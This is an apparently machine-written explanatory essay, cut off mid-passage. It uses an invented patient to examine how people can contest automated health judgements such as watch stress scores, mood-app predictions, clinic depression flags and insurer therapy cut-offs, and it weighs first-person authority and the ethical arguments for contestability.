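# Contesting automated judgements about one's own health and wellbeing

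## What it means to contest an automated judgement

Contesting an automated judgement means claiming that something a computer system has stated or decided about a person is wrong or unjustified, and asking for it to be reconsidered. Researchers use the term "contestability" for the possibility of doing this. Most of their work concerns loans, job applications, exams and welfare payments, but software now makes judgements about health and wellbeing too. It scores people's stress and sleep, estimates their risk of depression and helps insurers decide whose treatment to stop funding.

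An invented patient, Ruth, shows how varied these judgements are. In March a car knocked her off her bicycle. She broke an ankle, which has since needed a second operation, and began having panic attacks, for which she sees a therapist every week. Within a few days in September, automated systems make four judgements about her that she thinks are mistaken. Her watch records high stress for an evening that she spent contentedly watching her niece in a school play. An app on her phone predicts low mood. Her clinic's software flags her as at risk of depression. Her health insurer's software, after counting 24 sessions in six months, recommends ending her therapy.

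### Four outputs, one decision

All four are outputs, meaning any score, label, prediction or recommendation a system produces about a person. Ruth is the affected person each time, although she chose only the watch and the app and has never seen the software at the clinic or the insurer.

The watch is the simplest case. Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level*, a page from a watch manual, describes a stress score from 0 to 100. The watch calculates the score from heart-rate variability (small variations in the time between heartbeats) while the wearer is inactive. A score of 76 or more counts as high stress, and Ruth's was 81. The same page lists training, sleep and nutrition among the things that affect the score, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the wearer feels stressed.

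The mood app infers mood from behaviour. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* used phone location, screen use and call logs to predict how people felt, and *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* reviews evidence linking depression with reduced mobility, disturbed sleep and distinctive phone habits. Ruth has barely left home since her operation, which the app could misread as a sign of depression.

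At the clinic, the software works from health records. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* describes primary care as a prime target for such software because family doctors have trouble recognising depression among the other demands on them. A flag from the software is a reason to look more closely at the patient. *Development and external validation of an explainable machine learning model*, which presents a model for older adults with low haemoglobin, recommends using it to decide whom to assess first and advises against using it to diagnose.

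The insurer's software has a real counterpart in ALERT, a set of algorithms run by United, a large American insurer. United built ALERT to find patients at risk of suicide or substance use and later used it to find people it judged to be having too much therapy, according to a ProPublica investigation that DCReport (2024) republished. Two sessions a week for six weeks, or more than 20 sessions in six months, could trigger it. UnitedHealthcare's *NYAG and United Behavioral Health Outpatient Services Settlement Information* records the New York attorney general's allegation that the programme led to denials of coverage. The US Department of Labor, in *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M* (2021), found that United had flagged people in mental health treatment for review, and that many refusals of payment followed.

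In those cases a review came between the flag and the refusal, so how automated the refusal was depends on what the reviewers did. An automated decision is an output that settles what happens to a person with little or no human judgement. Ruth's insurer makes one when an employee approves a batch of recommendations without opening the files, and the payments stop. If the employee had read and weighed her therapist's notes, the recommendation would have remained an output, and the decision would have been the employee's.

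The watch is a wellbeing product, the clinic's software is a clinical tool, and the insurer's refusal is an institution's decision about care. In the United States, whether something is a wellbeing product or a medical device depends on what it is for. *General Wellness* (2026), from the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, explains that a 2016 law excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) adds that a wearable that estimates heart-rate variability or similar measures can count as a wellness product only if, among other conditions, its outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action. The FDA's guidance does not specifically address AI products, so the status of products like Ruth's mood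 app is unclear. These tests consider a product's purpose and general risks, and they give Ruth no way to argue that a particular score was wrong about her.

### From recorded features to a label

A model like the clinic's uses features, which are recorded facts about a person such as age, prescriptions and past diagnoses. Its developers fitted it to the records of earlier patients, and it uses Ruth's features to estimate the probability that she has depression. A threshold then turns the probability into a label. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this as a rule. Let p(x) be the probability that a person with features x has the condition, and let τ be the threshold. The label is 1 ("at risk") when p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The clinic has only an estimate of p(x), which the model computes from features that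 may contain recording errors.

The label can flag someone who does not have the condition (a false alarm) or fail to flag someone who does (a missed case). Lowering the threshold for flagging produces fewer missed cases but more false alarms.

Even a paper questionnaire involves a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The PHQ-9 asks nine questions about depressive symptoms, scores each from 0 to 3 and adds up the scores. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites pooled data from 42 studies and 44,503 people, in which a cutoff of 10 points correctly identified 85% of those with depression (the test's sensitivity) and correctly ruled it out in 85% of those without it (its specificity). The model in *A transparent four-feature speech model for depression screening* uses four features of a person's speech. Its developers set the cutoff, τ, at 0.170 to keep missed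 cases low. On 47 people kept out of the training data, the model reached 92% sensitivity and 57% specificity, but these estimates are rough because the group was so small.

Suppose that 100 people in every 1,000 are depressed. At those rates the questionnaire finds 85 of them, misses 15 and raises 135 false alarms. The speech model finds 92, misses 8 and raises 387 false alarms, so only about one in five of the people it flags is depressed.

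Low cutoffs are common in screening. *Development of a Recommendation Engine to University Student Mental Health Support* reports cutoffs of 14% for one anxiety model and 11% for its other models, compared with the usual 50%. A student with an estimated 12% chance of depression can get the same label as one with a 90% chance. If Ruth's estimate is 22% and her clinic uses a cutoff of 17%, she is flagged even though her estimated chance of not being depressed is 78%. She may want to know that before she decides what she disagrees with.

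Setting the threshold also means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. Freiesleben and colleagues use a term from philosophy, inductive risk, for the chance of error that a decision maker accepts, and they treat setting it as an ethical decision. After a false alarm at the clinic, Ruth may spend half an hour on a questionnaire and get an entry in her record that could affect her for years. At the insurer, the label means "more therapy than she needs", so a false alarm makes her lose the therapy. The insurer's limit of 20 sessions is also a threshold, though it involves no probability.

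### Contesting and its neighbours

People respond to an unwelcome output in several ways, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

| What Ruth does | Example | Her view of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | She tells the insurer that her panic attacks continue and asks it to reconsider ending her therapy | It is wrong or unjustified |
| Corrects data | She gets the clinic to delete a past depressive episode that belongs to another patient with her surname | A recorded fact behind it is wrong |
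| Asks for an explanation | She asks the clinic which entries raised her estimate | She may not have one yet |
| Seeks recourse | She asks the app what she could do to get a better prediction next week | It was right, and she wants a different one |
| Opts out | She switches off stress tracking | She wants no more results of this kind |
| Complains | She objects that the insurer's letter came three weeks after the payments stopped | It may be right, but the insurer treated her badly |

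Of the ideas related to contesting, researchers have studied recourse most, but recourse assumes that the data behind a decision are right, which a person who contests denies. In computer science, recourse means advice on what a person could change about herself to get a different result, such as paying off a debt so that the bank's model will approve her loan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, point out that this makes sense only when the bank's data are correct and complete. Someone who did default on several loans can use such advice, but someone wrongly recorded as a defaulter needs the bank to correct its record. Freiesleben and colleagues make the contrast more general. They describe a person who follows recourse advice as trying to change both the facts and the decision, so that she gets the loan and also repays it, whereas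 a person who contests maintains that the facts already supported her and that the decision should change to match them.

Ruth's case shows the difference. The insurer's recourse advice would be to have fewer than 20 therapy sessions so that it keeps paying. That is accurate, but she would have to give up her therapy to keep it covered. The app's advice would be to get out more, although her ankle cannot yet bear her weight. Neither piece of advice is a lie, but both assume that the result was right and that Ruth is what should change.

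Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse and contesting involve different relationships between the person and the institution. Recourse is about the next decision and assumes the two will cooperate, whereas contesting a past decision is adversarial, since the institution may have reasons to prefer that nobody finds the error. A person seeking recourse needs to know which features she can change, but to contest a decision she often needs to know about features that should never have counted, which tend to be ones she cannot change, such as race or age. Since an institution seldom knows which situation it faces, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a notice that offers both routes. The notice tells the person what would have produced a better result, whom to contact if she already fits that description, and how long she has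 to make the changes if she does not.

Correcting data overlaps with contesting a judgement and is often the quickest way to win, but it isn't always enough. The other patient's depressive episode is a false entry, and deleting it may bring Ruth's estimate below the clinic's cutoff. But the app's location data are accurate, since she did stay at home for two weeks. The app has no record that her ankle kept her there, and a form that lets her fix only wrong entries gives her nowhere to mention it.

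People usually need an explanation of a judgement before they can contest it, but the explanation does not replace contesting. The Houston school district used a statistical system to rate teachers and ended some contracts based on the ratings, while the company behind the system kept its method secret. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts that twelve teachers and their union won in court because they had too little information to challenge the result. Yet a person can have a full explanation and no way to use it. For example, Ruth's insurer could tell her exactly which rule she triggered and still refuse to discuss it.

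How Ruth can contest a judgement depends on who controls the result. If the app has an override, which lets her replace or reject an output without anyone's permission, she could change its "low" to "content". To contest the insurer's decision, she needs an appeal, which is a request that an institution review its own decision. She probably also needs human review, in which a person with the competence and authority to change the result examines it afresh. She may prefer not to contest the clinic's flag, even though she thinks it is wrong, because it is her best evidence that her therapy should continue.

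### What people expect, and how far the idea reaches

The idea that people should be able to contest decisions about them predates software. American constitutional law forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process, which generally includes a chance to challenge the decision. European data protection law applied a similar principle to computing. A 1995 directive restricted decisions made by machines alone, and the regulation that replaced it gives people a right to contest some of them. In 2017, Hirsch and colleagues proposed contestability as a design principle in their work on software that evaluates psychotherapists, who were both its expert users and the people it judged. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) developed the idea for professionals who use decision-support software, and argued that contestability has advantages over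 transparency and explainability. Under their model, a patient's doctor, rather than the patient, can contest the software's judgement, and the patient may never know that it was contested.

The wider public's expectations are less clear, but one useful source of evidence is the response to eight ethical principles for AI that the Australian government proposed in 2019. One of these principles, contestability, called for "an efficient process" by which a person could challenge an algorithm's use or output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 of 116 published responses that touched on the subject. Respondents disagreed about what contestability is, with some treating it as a principle in its own right and others as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. They largely agreed that it protects individuals against more powerful decision makers,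 and many wanted legislation to back it and a remedy for people whose challenges succeed.

Most respondents pictured the same process that people already use to challenge human decisions. A person learns of the decision and of the right to challenge it, gets an explanation, asks for a review and receives a new decision. The review might be internal or carried out by an ombudsman, tribunal or court. The college of radiologists wanted existing health bodies to keep handling medical complaints. Many respondents insisted on a human reviewer, though the National Australia Bank objected that a human reviewer may introduce bias and make decisions that are hard to reproduce. No respondent described in any detail how a person would lodge a challenge.

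Lyons and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains some of this, since reviewers trained on human error may not recognise a model's errors. They also warn that their sample leans towards universities and companies. It is therefore good evidence of what organisations are prepared to offer, but much weaker evidence of what someone in Ruth's position would ask for.

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define contestability. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" to cover several remedies, including reviewing the decision, correcting it and running the procedure again. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision. They contrast this with the broad definition of Alfrink and colleagues, in which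 a contestable system is open to human intervention throughout its life, from design onwards.

The narrow definition suits Ruth's dispute with her insurer because it specifies what the insurer owes her and what she has to show. It is poorly suited to questions about the system, which the broad definition covers, such as whether a limit of 20 sessions makes sense for anyone, or whether an insurer should use software meant for finding suicidal patients to identify those whose care is expensive. Huang and Grote have a good reason to separate these questions from disputes over individual cases. Developers and institutions must show that a system is reliable, using statistics that few patients could check, while a person contesting a judgement has to find the error in her own case.

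A right to contest individual decisions does not always stop a bad system. For four years, the Australian government sent people debt notices based on automated matching of welfare and tax records, and pressed them to prove that they owed nothing. Many recipients never contested their notices. Some went to a tribunal and had their debts overturned, but the system kept running. Lyons and colleagues note that the government did not concede that the system was unlawful until after a class action.

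Another limit of the narrow definition is that it presupposes a decision. This matters more for health than for loans. A stress score of 81 doesn't deprive Ruth of anything, so there is nothing to revoke. She is disputing a claim about her own feelings on a particular evening, which she experienced firsthand.

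## Whose word counts on how a person is

Ruth's account of her evening at the school play and her watch's reading of her heart can both be right. Whether they conflict depends on the score's ground truth, the fact or measurement used to judge whether the score is correct. A better heart monitor could settle the matter if the score is about the timing of her heartbeats, but no monitor could if it is about how she felt, for which her own account is the best evidence.

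Health software makes at least five kinds of claim about people, and the affected person is a better judge of some than of others.

| Claim | Ground truth | What the affected person knows best | What an instrument or clinician knows better | What nobody yet knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact: "You slept 7 hours 50 minutes" | An overnight recording of brain activity | When she went to bed and whether she got up in the night | How many minutes she slept | Exactly where sleep ends and waking begins |
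| Bodily state: "Your heart-rate variability is low" | An electrocardiogram | What she was doing at the time | The measurement itself | What one low reading means for her |
| Present feeling: "You are stressed" | Her sincere report | How she feels | Bodily signs that she has not noticed | How to measure a feeling without relying on anyone's report |
| Diagnosis: "You may have depression" | A clinician's assessment against agreed criteria | Her symptoms and what they stop her doing | Which conditions cause such symptoms | Where ordinary distress becomes illness |
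| Forecast: "You are likely to relapse within a month" | What happens in that month | Her plans, and recent changes in her life | How often people with similar records relapse | Whether she will |

A sleep tracker can be wrong about how long its wearer slept. Sleep laboratories use polysomnography, which records brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone, and a technician then scores each half-minute as sleep or waking. For *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025), 62 adults wore consumer devices during a night of polysomnography at an Antwerp sleep centre. One device, the Garmin Vivosmart 4, yielded usable data for 25 people. It overestimated sleep by an average of 38 minutes, because it missed most of the time people spent awake after first falling asleep, recording 4 minutes of it where the laboratory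 recorded 42. Errors on single nights could be larger, with 95% expected to fall between 83 minutes too little sleep and 160 minutes too much. Movement sensors have trouble telling sleep from lying still, so someone who remembers reading for half an hour at 3 a.m. has good grounds for contesting her watch's total.

Ruth cannot feel her heart-rate variability, so she has to rely on an instrument to measure it. Her watch is not the best one for this because it estimates the gaps between heartbeats from the blood flow under her skin. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* warns that such estimates are vulnerable to noise and lack clinical validation for formal decisions.

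A diagnosis depends more on the patient's word than the clinical label suggests. A high score on a questionnaire like the PHQ-9 comes from the patient's own answers, sorted into categories that someone else chose. Ruth has no special authority over whether her symptoms amount to depression, but if she denies having the symptoms at all, the clinic's software has only patterns in her records as evidence that she is wrong.

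Forecasts are harder to contest because the outcome has not happened yet. If an app gives Ruth a 30% chance of relapse and she stays well, that does not make the forecast wrong, since it also gave her a 70% chance of staying well. Its developers can check such forecasts only across many people, by seeing whether about 30 in every 100 given that estimate relapse. Even this check can mislead, because a forecast may prompt help that prevents the relapse. Ruth can still contest the evidence, for example by pointing out that the app has no record of her change in medication.

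### What a stress score measures

The largest test of how well a watch's readings match people's feelings comes from a Leiden University project that aims to build an early warning system for depression in students. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from up to 781 students who wore the Vivosmart 4 for about three months. Four times a day, the students rated the statements "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7 in a phone survey, and each morning they rated how well they had slept. The researchers averaged the watch's stress readings over the half-hour around each survey, then tested whether a student's readings were above their usual level when the student's own ratings were too.

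The researchers expressed the results as standardised associations, where 0 means that two measures do not move together at all and 1 means that they move together perfectly. For sleep, the association was 0.26. When a student rated a night's sleep one point better, the watch recorded about 20 more minutes of sleep. That link is modest, but nobody should expect sleep length and sleep quality to match perfectly. For tiredness, the researchers used Garmin's "body battery", a score for the body's energy reserves, and found an association of −0.082. The association is negative, as expected, because a fuller battery should mean less tiredness, but it is weak.

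For stress, the association was 0.026. Each extra point of felt stress went with a rise of about half a point in the watch's score, which runs from 0 to 100. The score would therefore rise by about 3 points on average if a student went from "not at all" stressed to "very much". For a substantial number of students, the estimated score was lower when they felt more stressed. Averaging the readings over longer or shorter periods, or before or after the survey, made little difference.

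The study is limited because it excluded people with moderate or severe depression and most participants reported little stress, which left less variation for the watch to match. A single question may also be too crude a measure of something as varied as stress. Garmin's supplier keeps the algorithm secret, and the scores cluster suspiciously at 25, the top of the resting range. Siepe and colleagues speculate that this prevents the watch from reporting stress too often. Other research supports the study's result, however. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of studies of college students, describes a study in which heart rate alone tracked self-reported stress better than the Garmin score did.

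One likely reason for the mismatch is that hearts respond to excitement much as they do to worry. *Are you stressed or just excited?* asked 95 Dutch students about their emotions five times a day for 28 days while they wore Garmin watches. The watches' stress scores were higher when the students felt moderately or strongly positive emotions, and lower when they felt calm or relaxed. The scores were not associated with negative emotions. Ruth's score of 81 during her niece's play fits this pattern.

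A low stress score doesn't prove that someone is calm either. In *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026), a small proof-of-concept study, models that used only wearable signals recognised more than 83% of episodes of physical stress and recovery, but mistook half of the episodes of psychological stress for rest. Adding saliva measurements of cortisol, a stress hormone, greatly reduced the confusion, but ordinary watches can't measure cortisol.

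Defenders of the watches reply that critics are testing for something the watches do not measure. TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* argues that Garmin's score concerns physiological stress, which exercise and excitement can cause as easily as anxiety can, and that wrist sensors cannot read moods. This is a fair defence of the measurement. Siepe and colleagues themselves say that their results do not make the score useless or incorrect, since it may contain information that self-reports lack. A high score on a happy evening might still be a sign that Ruth's body needs rest.

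Ding, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Data Engagement Reconsidered*, distinguish a medical sense of stress, the body's response to any demand, from a psychological sense, the feeling of being under pressure. People usually mean the feeling, and most do not know the distinction, so the medical sense is a weaker defence of the word on the screen than of the measurement behind it. Garmin's manual does little to clarify this, saying that knowing their stress level can help owners "identify stressful moments", which most readers would take to mean moments they found stressful. By contrast, Google's help page for its health app defines stress as the body's response to everyday demands, gives a promotion as one possible source, and explains that the app combines heart signals with moods that users enter. The wearables maker Whoop also treats its stress score as physiological, but TechRadar's reviewer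 learned that by asking the app's chatbot.

The word therefore misleads, even if the number is accurate. *Are you stressed or just excited?* reaches the same conclusion about the name "Stress Score", and *Why we should stress about stress scores* (2025) calls for better terminology and more user involvement. The word also determines what Ruth can contest. She would have little to object to if her watch showed "high arousal", but if it shows "high stress" in the sense most people use, she has better evidence than the watch does about whether that is true. A company that advertises insight into stressful moments can't fairly answer her complaint by saying that "stress" only referred to her heart.

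### The case for taking people at their word

Philosophers use "first-person authority" for the presumption that what people sincerely say about their own present feelings is true unless there is strong reason to doubt it. One argument for it is that an observer has to infer that someone is content from signs such as her pulse or expression, and can go wrong at each step, whereas she can tell without checking them.

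Another argument is that feelings are unlike injuries. Ruth could have a broken ankle without noticing it, but her contentment is largely a matter of how the evening feels to her. If every moment of the play felt pleasant, it is hard to see how she could really have been feeling stressed, rather than having a fast heartbeat.

A stress detector learns from examples already labelled as stressed or not, so it can be no better than those labels. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) describes the usual sources of labels as people's own reports, the stressful task that researchers gave them, and biological markers. Labelling by task counts everyone who sat a difficult test as stressed, including those who enjoyed it. Biological markers such as cortisol measure the body's response, and researchers have to ask people how they feel to learn whether the markers match a feeling.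 When a detector's result differs from Ruth's own report of her feelings, that result is a generalisation from other people's reports or from assumptions about their reactions.

A generalisation can sometimes be more accurate than an individual's answer, particularly if the answers are unreliable. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, a review of smartphone questionnaires, found robust evidence of validity or reliability for relatively few of them. Many borrowed questions from older questionnaires that were not designed to measure stress at a particular moment. But people can know how they feel even when a questionnaire measures it poorly. Ruth may hesitate between a 2 and a 3 on a scale and still be certain that she enjoyed the play.

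The presumption has limits even for present feelings. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often misjudge their current experience. He gives the example of a husband who sincerely denies being angry about the dishes when his wife can see that he is. People are even worse at identifying causes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, yet none of them gave its position as a reason. Ruth's report that she feels low is therefore more reliable than her explanation that her ankle is the cause.

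Memory also weakens her authority, since "I was calm all week" summarises many moments, some of which she has forgotten. Feedback may weaken it further, as some studies suggest that people doubt their own feelings after seeing a contrary result. None of this justifies trusting the watch by default. Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* quotes Eiko Fried, who co-wrote the Garmin study, as saying that its stress data are "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress". An observer who doubts Ruth needs evidence about this feeling on this occasion. Her being a psychiatric patient is not such evidence, and disbelieving her for that reason alone would be what philosophers call an epistemic injustice.

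### Insomnia, mania, drinking and suicidal thoughts

Insomnia seems to be a clear case of people misjudging their own condition. In *Association between sleep state misperception and bedtime behavior*, patients with chronic insomnia reported sleeping 62 minutes less than a comparison group, although recordings showed that they had slept 39 minutes more. Reported and recorded sleep times had a correlation of 0.63 in the comparison group, but the correlation among patients was not significant. *Temporal changes in the discrepancy between subjective and objective sleep* notes that some people make the opposite mistake and consider their sleep adequate when it is short or broken.

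A good recording should therefore prevail on the number of minutes, but it is less clear whether the patients are wrong about having felt awake. In *Multimodal assessment of sleep-wake perception in insomnia disorder*, Schneider, Fehér and colleagues (2025) repeatedly woke 30 patients and 30 good sleepers during recorded non-REM sleep and asked whether they had just been awake or asleep. On average, the patients answered "awake" 59% of the time and the good sleepers 49%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups were confident of their answers. Standard sleep measures did not predict who would answer "awake", but a kind of fast brain activity linked to arousal did.

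The sleepers may therefore have noticed something that standard sleep scoring leaves out. *Reconsidering sleep perception in insomnia* (2023) discusses whether such patients misperceive their sleep or whether ordinary recordings miss wake-like activity in the brain. *Sleep State Misperception in Insomnia* offers some support for the second explanation. Among its 20 patients, those who underestimated their sleep slept about as long as the others but had more brief arousals in the brain. The sample is small. Schneider and colleagues' patients also estimated their total sleep fairly accurately on average, so not everyone with insomnia underestimates their sleep.

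A normal sleep recording does not refute a diagnosis of insomnia, because the main criterion is the person's complaint of poor sleep. A watch recording of seven hours may show that a patient was wrong to believe she slept for three, but it does not justify telling her that she slept well.

Mania raises a different problem. It is a state of abnormally high energy and elevated or irritable mood that occurs in bipolar disorder, and a person in a manic episode may truthfully say that she has never felt better. She is still the authority on how she feels, but whether she is ill is a matter of diagnosis, and she may lack insight, meaning the recognition that she is ill. Chang and Huang (2025), in *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, describe poor insight as a significant obstacle to managing the disorder. Insight is a matter of degree, and among their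 52 inpatients with mania it tended to be better in older people and in those who had been ill for longer.

Studies of self-monitoring show the same split between depression and mania. In *Mood, activity, and sleep measured via daily smartphone-based self-monitoring*, people's ratings of their own mood tracked clinicians' ratings of depression but not of mania. Its participants included healthy people, which makes a link with mania harder to detect. *Electronic self-monitoring of mood using IT platforms in adult patients*, an older review of seven studies, found a clear match with clinicians' ratings of mania in only two studies, and in a third study after six weeks.

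Phone sensors can fill some of this gap, but not reliably. *Using Smartphones to Monitor Bipolar Disorder Symptoms*, a year-long pilot study, found that distance travelled and number of calls predicted patients' overall level of manic symptoms, while self-reported mood did not. But when a patient's manic symptoms increased, the phone tended to record less movement, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Such data might justify a call from a clinician who knows the patient, but on their own they are too inconsistent to prove the patient wrong.

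When someone denies drinking, first-person authority hardly applies. How much she drank last week is a fact about her behaviour, and she may have forgotten, poured larger measures than she realised, or be lying. Some blood tests can detect heavy drinking over recent weeks, and a positive result is strong evidence against a denial. An app that infers drinking from late nights near bars has much weaker evidence, which her denial should usually outweigh. She is still the best source on whether she craves alcohol and why she drinks, if she is willing to say.

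A person knows about her own suicidal thoughts better than any clinician or model could, but she may deny having them out of shame, or because she fears being sent to hospital or losing her children. First-person authority applies only to sincere statements, and nobody else can be sure which statements are sincere. Her denial is weaker evidence the more she stands to lose by disclosing the thoughts.

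### When people dismiss a crisis flag

Suppose a mental health app has 10,000 users, of whom 100 are in a suicidal crisis. Its model flags 80 of the 100, along with 495 people who are not in crisis. The app tells all 575 that they may be at risk and gives them a button to dismiss the flag. Suppose 90% of the 495 who are not in crisis press the button, and so do 40% of the 80 who are, some to hide their thoughts and others because they do not see that they are in danger.

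| Group | In crisis | Not in crisis | Share in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Flagged, and let the flag stand | 48 | about 50 | 49% |
| Flagged, and dismissed the flag | 32 | about 445 | 7% |

Listening to users makes the flags much more accurate. About one in seven of all flagged people is in crisis, compared with about one in two of those who let the flag stand. The button removes about 445 false alarms. Adjusting the model's threshold could not remove as many without missing more people in crisis, unless the model had information that only the users have.

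But 32 people in crisis have also dismissed their flags. If the button cancels all help, the app reaches 48 of the 100 people who need it instead of 80. A dismissal lowers the chance that a flagged person is in crisis from 14% to 7%, but 7% is still about seven times the rate among all users.

These percentages are invented, and the 40% would depend on what the button does. A dismissal is weaker evidence of how someone is when it can cancel more. If pressing the button prevented a police visit, for example, people hiding suicidal thoughts would have a strong reason to press it. If 70% of those in crisis did so, only 24 would remain flagged.

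Letting users veto an automated judgement, as some researchers propose, is easier to defend for the crisis label than for the safety response. About 93% of the people who dismiss the flag are right. The app should stop describing them as in crisis, keep the label out of their health records and never present it to others as fact. It should accept their own account, because the model has no better evidence about what they are thinking.

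Whether to keep offering help is a separate decision, which depends on how much the help burdens people who do not need it. To keep in touch with the 32, the app would have to contact about 14 people who are not in crisis for each one who is. That ratio seems acceptable for a message with a helpline number, or perhaps for one call from a trained counsellor. It is far too high for sending police to someone's door, which can frighten or injure people and teach them to hide their thoughts next time. A dismissal should therefore rule out forceful measures unless there is other evidence of danger, but leave gentle ones in place. The model never flagged 20 of the people in crisis, so the app should also let anyone ask for help without a flag.

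## The ethical case for letting people contest

Ruth may be the best judge of how she felt at the school play, but that alone does not oblige anyone to listen to her. Philosophers and ethicists have given several reasons why someone should, based on the mistakes that models make, people's need to plan their lives, respect, the credibility of patients and patients' existing rights. Some of these reasons may support a strong claim against Ruth's insurer but none against the maker of her watch.

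### Mistakes that the patient can see

The simplest argument is practical:

1. Automated systems make mistakes about individuals.
2. The affected person often knows a fact that would expose the mistake and that the system lacks.
3. Letting her contest the output gets that fact to someone who can act on it, and does more good than harm.
4. So she should be able to contest it.

The systems make mistakes. At the rates given earlier, the PHQ-9 questionnaire misclassifies 150 people in every 1,000 and the speech model misclassifies 395. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, add that the personal data behind a diagnosis may be outdated, one-sided or incomplete. Patients often know the missing fact, as Ruth does when the app mistakes a broken ankle for low mood.

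The claim that contesting does more good than harm is easier to doubt. If a model is usually right, patients who overrule it may forgo treatment they need. Suppose that 80% of the people a model misjudges contest the result, as do 10% of those it judges correctly. Suppose also that a reviewer accepts 75% of the sound challenges and 10% of the unsound ones.

| Mistakes per 1,000 people if nobody can contest | If every challenge succeeds | If a reviewer decides |
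|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 49 |
| 20 | 102 | about 18 |
| 5 | about 100 | about 12 |

On these invented figures, accepting every challenge always makes things worse. Review halves the mistakes of the least accurate model but more than doubles those of the most accurate one. It reduces mistakes only when the model makes more than about 16 per 1,000 people, and a more careful reviewer would lower that threshold. The objection is therefore strong against careless review of an excellent model, but weak against reviewing the depression tools above, which make far more than 16 mistakes per 1,000.

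The table also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the insurer wrongly keeps paying for Ruth's therapy, it loses some money, but wrongly stopping may undo her recovery. And the 10% figure would be much too high for claims about present feelings. People who reject a stress score because they feel calm are usually right about feeling calm, so a company could reasonably accept every such challenge.

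Contesting also gives the affected person work that arguably belongs to the software's maker. Ruth has to notice the mistake, gather evidence and write the letter, unpaid and possibly while ill. A company might also test its software less if it expects customers to catch the errors. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes the danger using the example of Australia's automated welfare debts. The system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so it credited seasonal workers with earnings in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. The government could have found the flaw by trying the formula on a few seasonal workers before it sent any notices.

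This is a good objection to replacing testing with contesting. But both are still needed, because no test on a large population will reveal that Ruth's clinic has filed another patient's depressive episode under her name. The objection is also a reason for the maker or the institution to pay for the process. Whichever pays should treat a run of successful challenges as evidence of a fault in the system.

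### Planning a life around other people's decisions

People's plans often depend on a chain of steps. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after a family. A refusal at one step disrupts all the later ones. Ruth needs therapy to control her panic attacks, and may need to control them before she can go back to work.

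Venkatasubramanian and Alfano conclude that people need a dependable way to get bad decisions reversed. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which provides a benefit now and would still provide it if circumstances changed. Friendship is an example, because a friend would still help if helping became harder. A working appeals process is similar. It benefits even insured people who never use it, because they can start therapy without worrying that a clerical error will end it.

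They call this good "recourse", using the word more broadly than usual to include appeals against mistaken decisions, so most of their argument also applies to contesting. Two of their worries do not apply, because they arise only when a person is following advice. An institution may change its model before she has finished following the advice, and she may blame herself if the advice is too burdensome to follow.

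Vredenburgh turns a similar concern into a right. Her central idea is informed self-advocacy, by which she means a set of abilities to represent one's interests to decision makers and pursue them within an institution. People need to have some say in the rules, to be able to adjust their behaviour to them, and to hold decision makers to account for mistakes. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of this, because nobody will tell him what he has supposedly done. Her argument is roughly this:

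1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that have power over them and that they cannot avoid.
2. Institutions that do not disclose their rules and reasons threaten that interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it, and their cost is tolerable.
4. So these institutions owe people explanations.

The conclusion is about explanations, but it also supports contesting, because Vredenburgh sees the right to explanation as one of several rights that depend on each other, including a right to appeal.

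The argument applies only to institutions that people cannot avoid. It therefore gives Ruth a claim against her insurer, because she cannot easily do without insurance, and probably against the clinic. It gives her no claim against the company that makes her watch, because she can take the watch off. That would change if an employer or insurer required her to wear it.

### Whether people need explanations, and can use them

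Vredenburgh uses a case from hiring to argue that Ruth needs more than some evidence of a mistake. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months before. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator.

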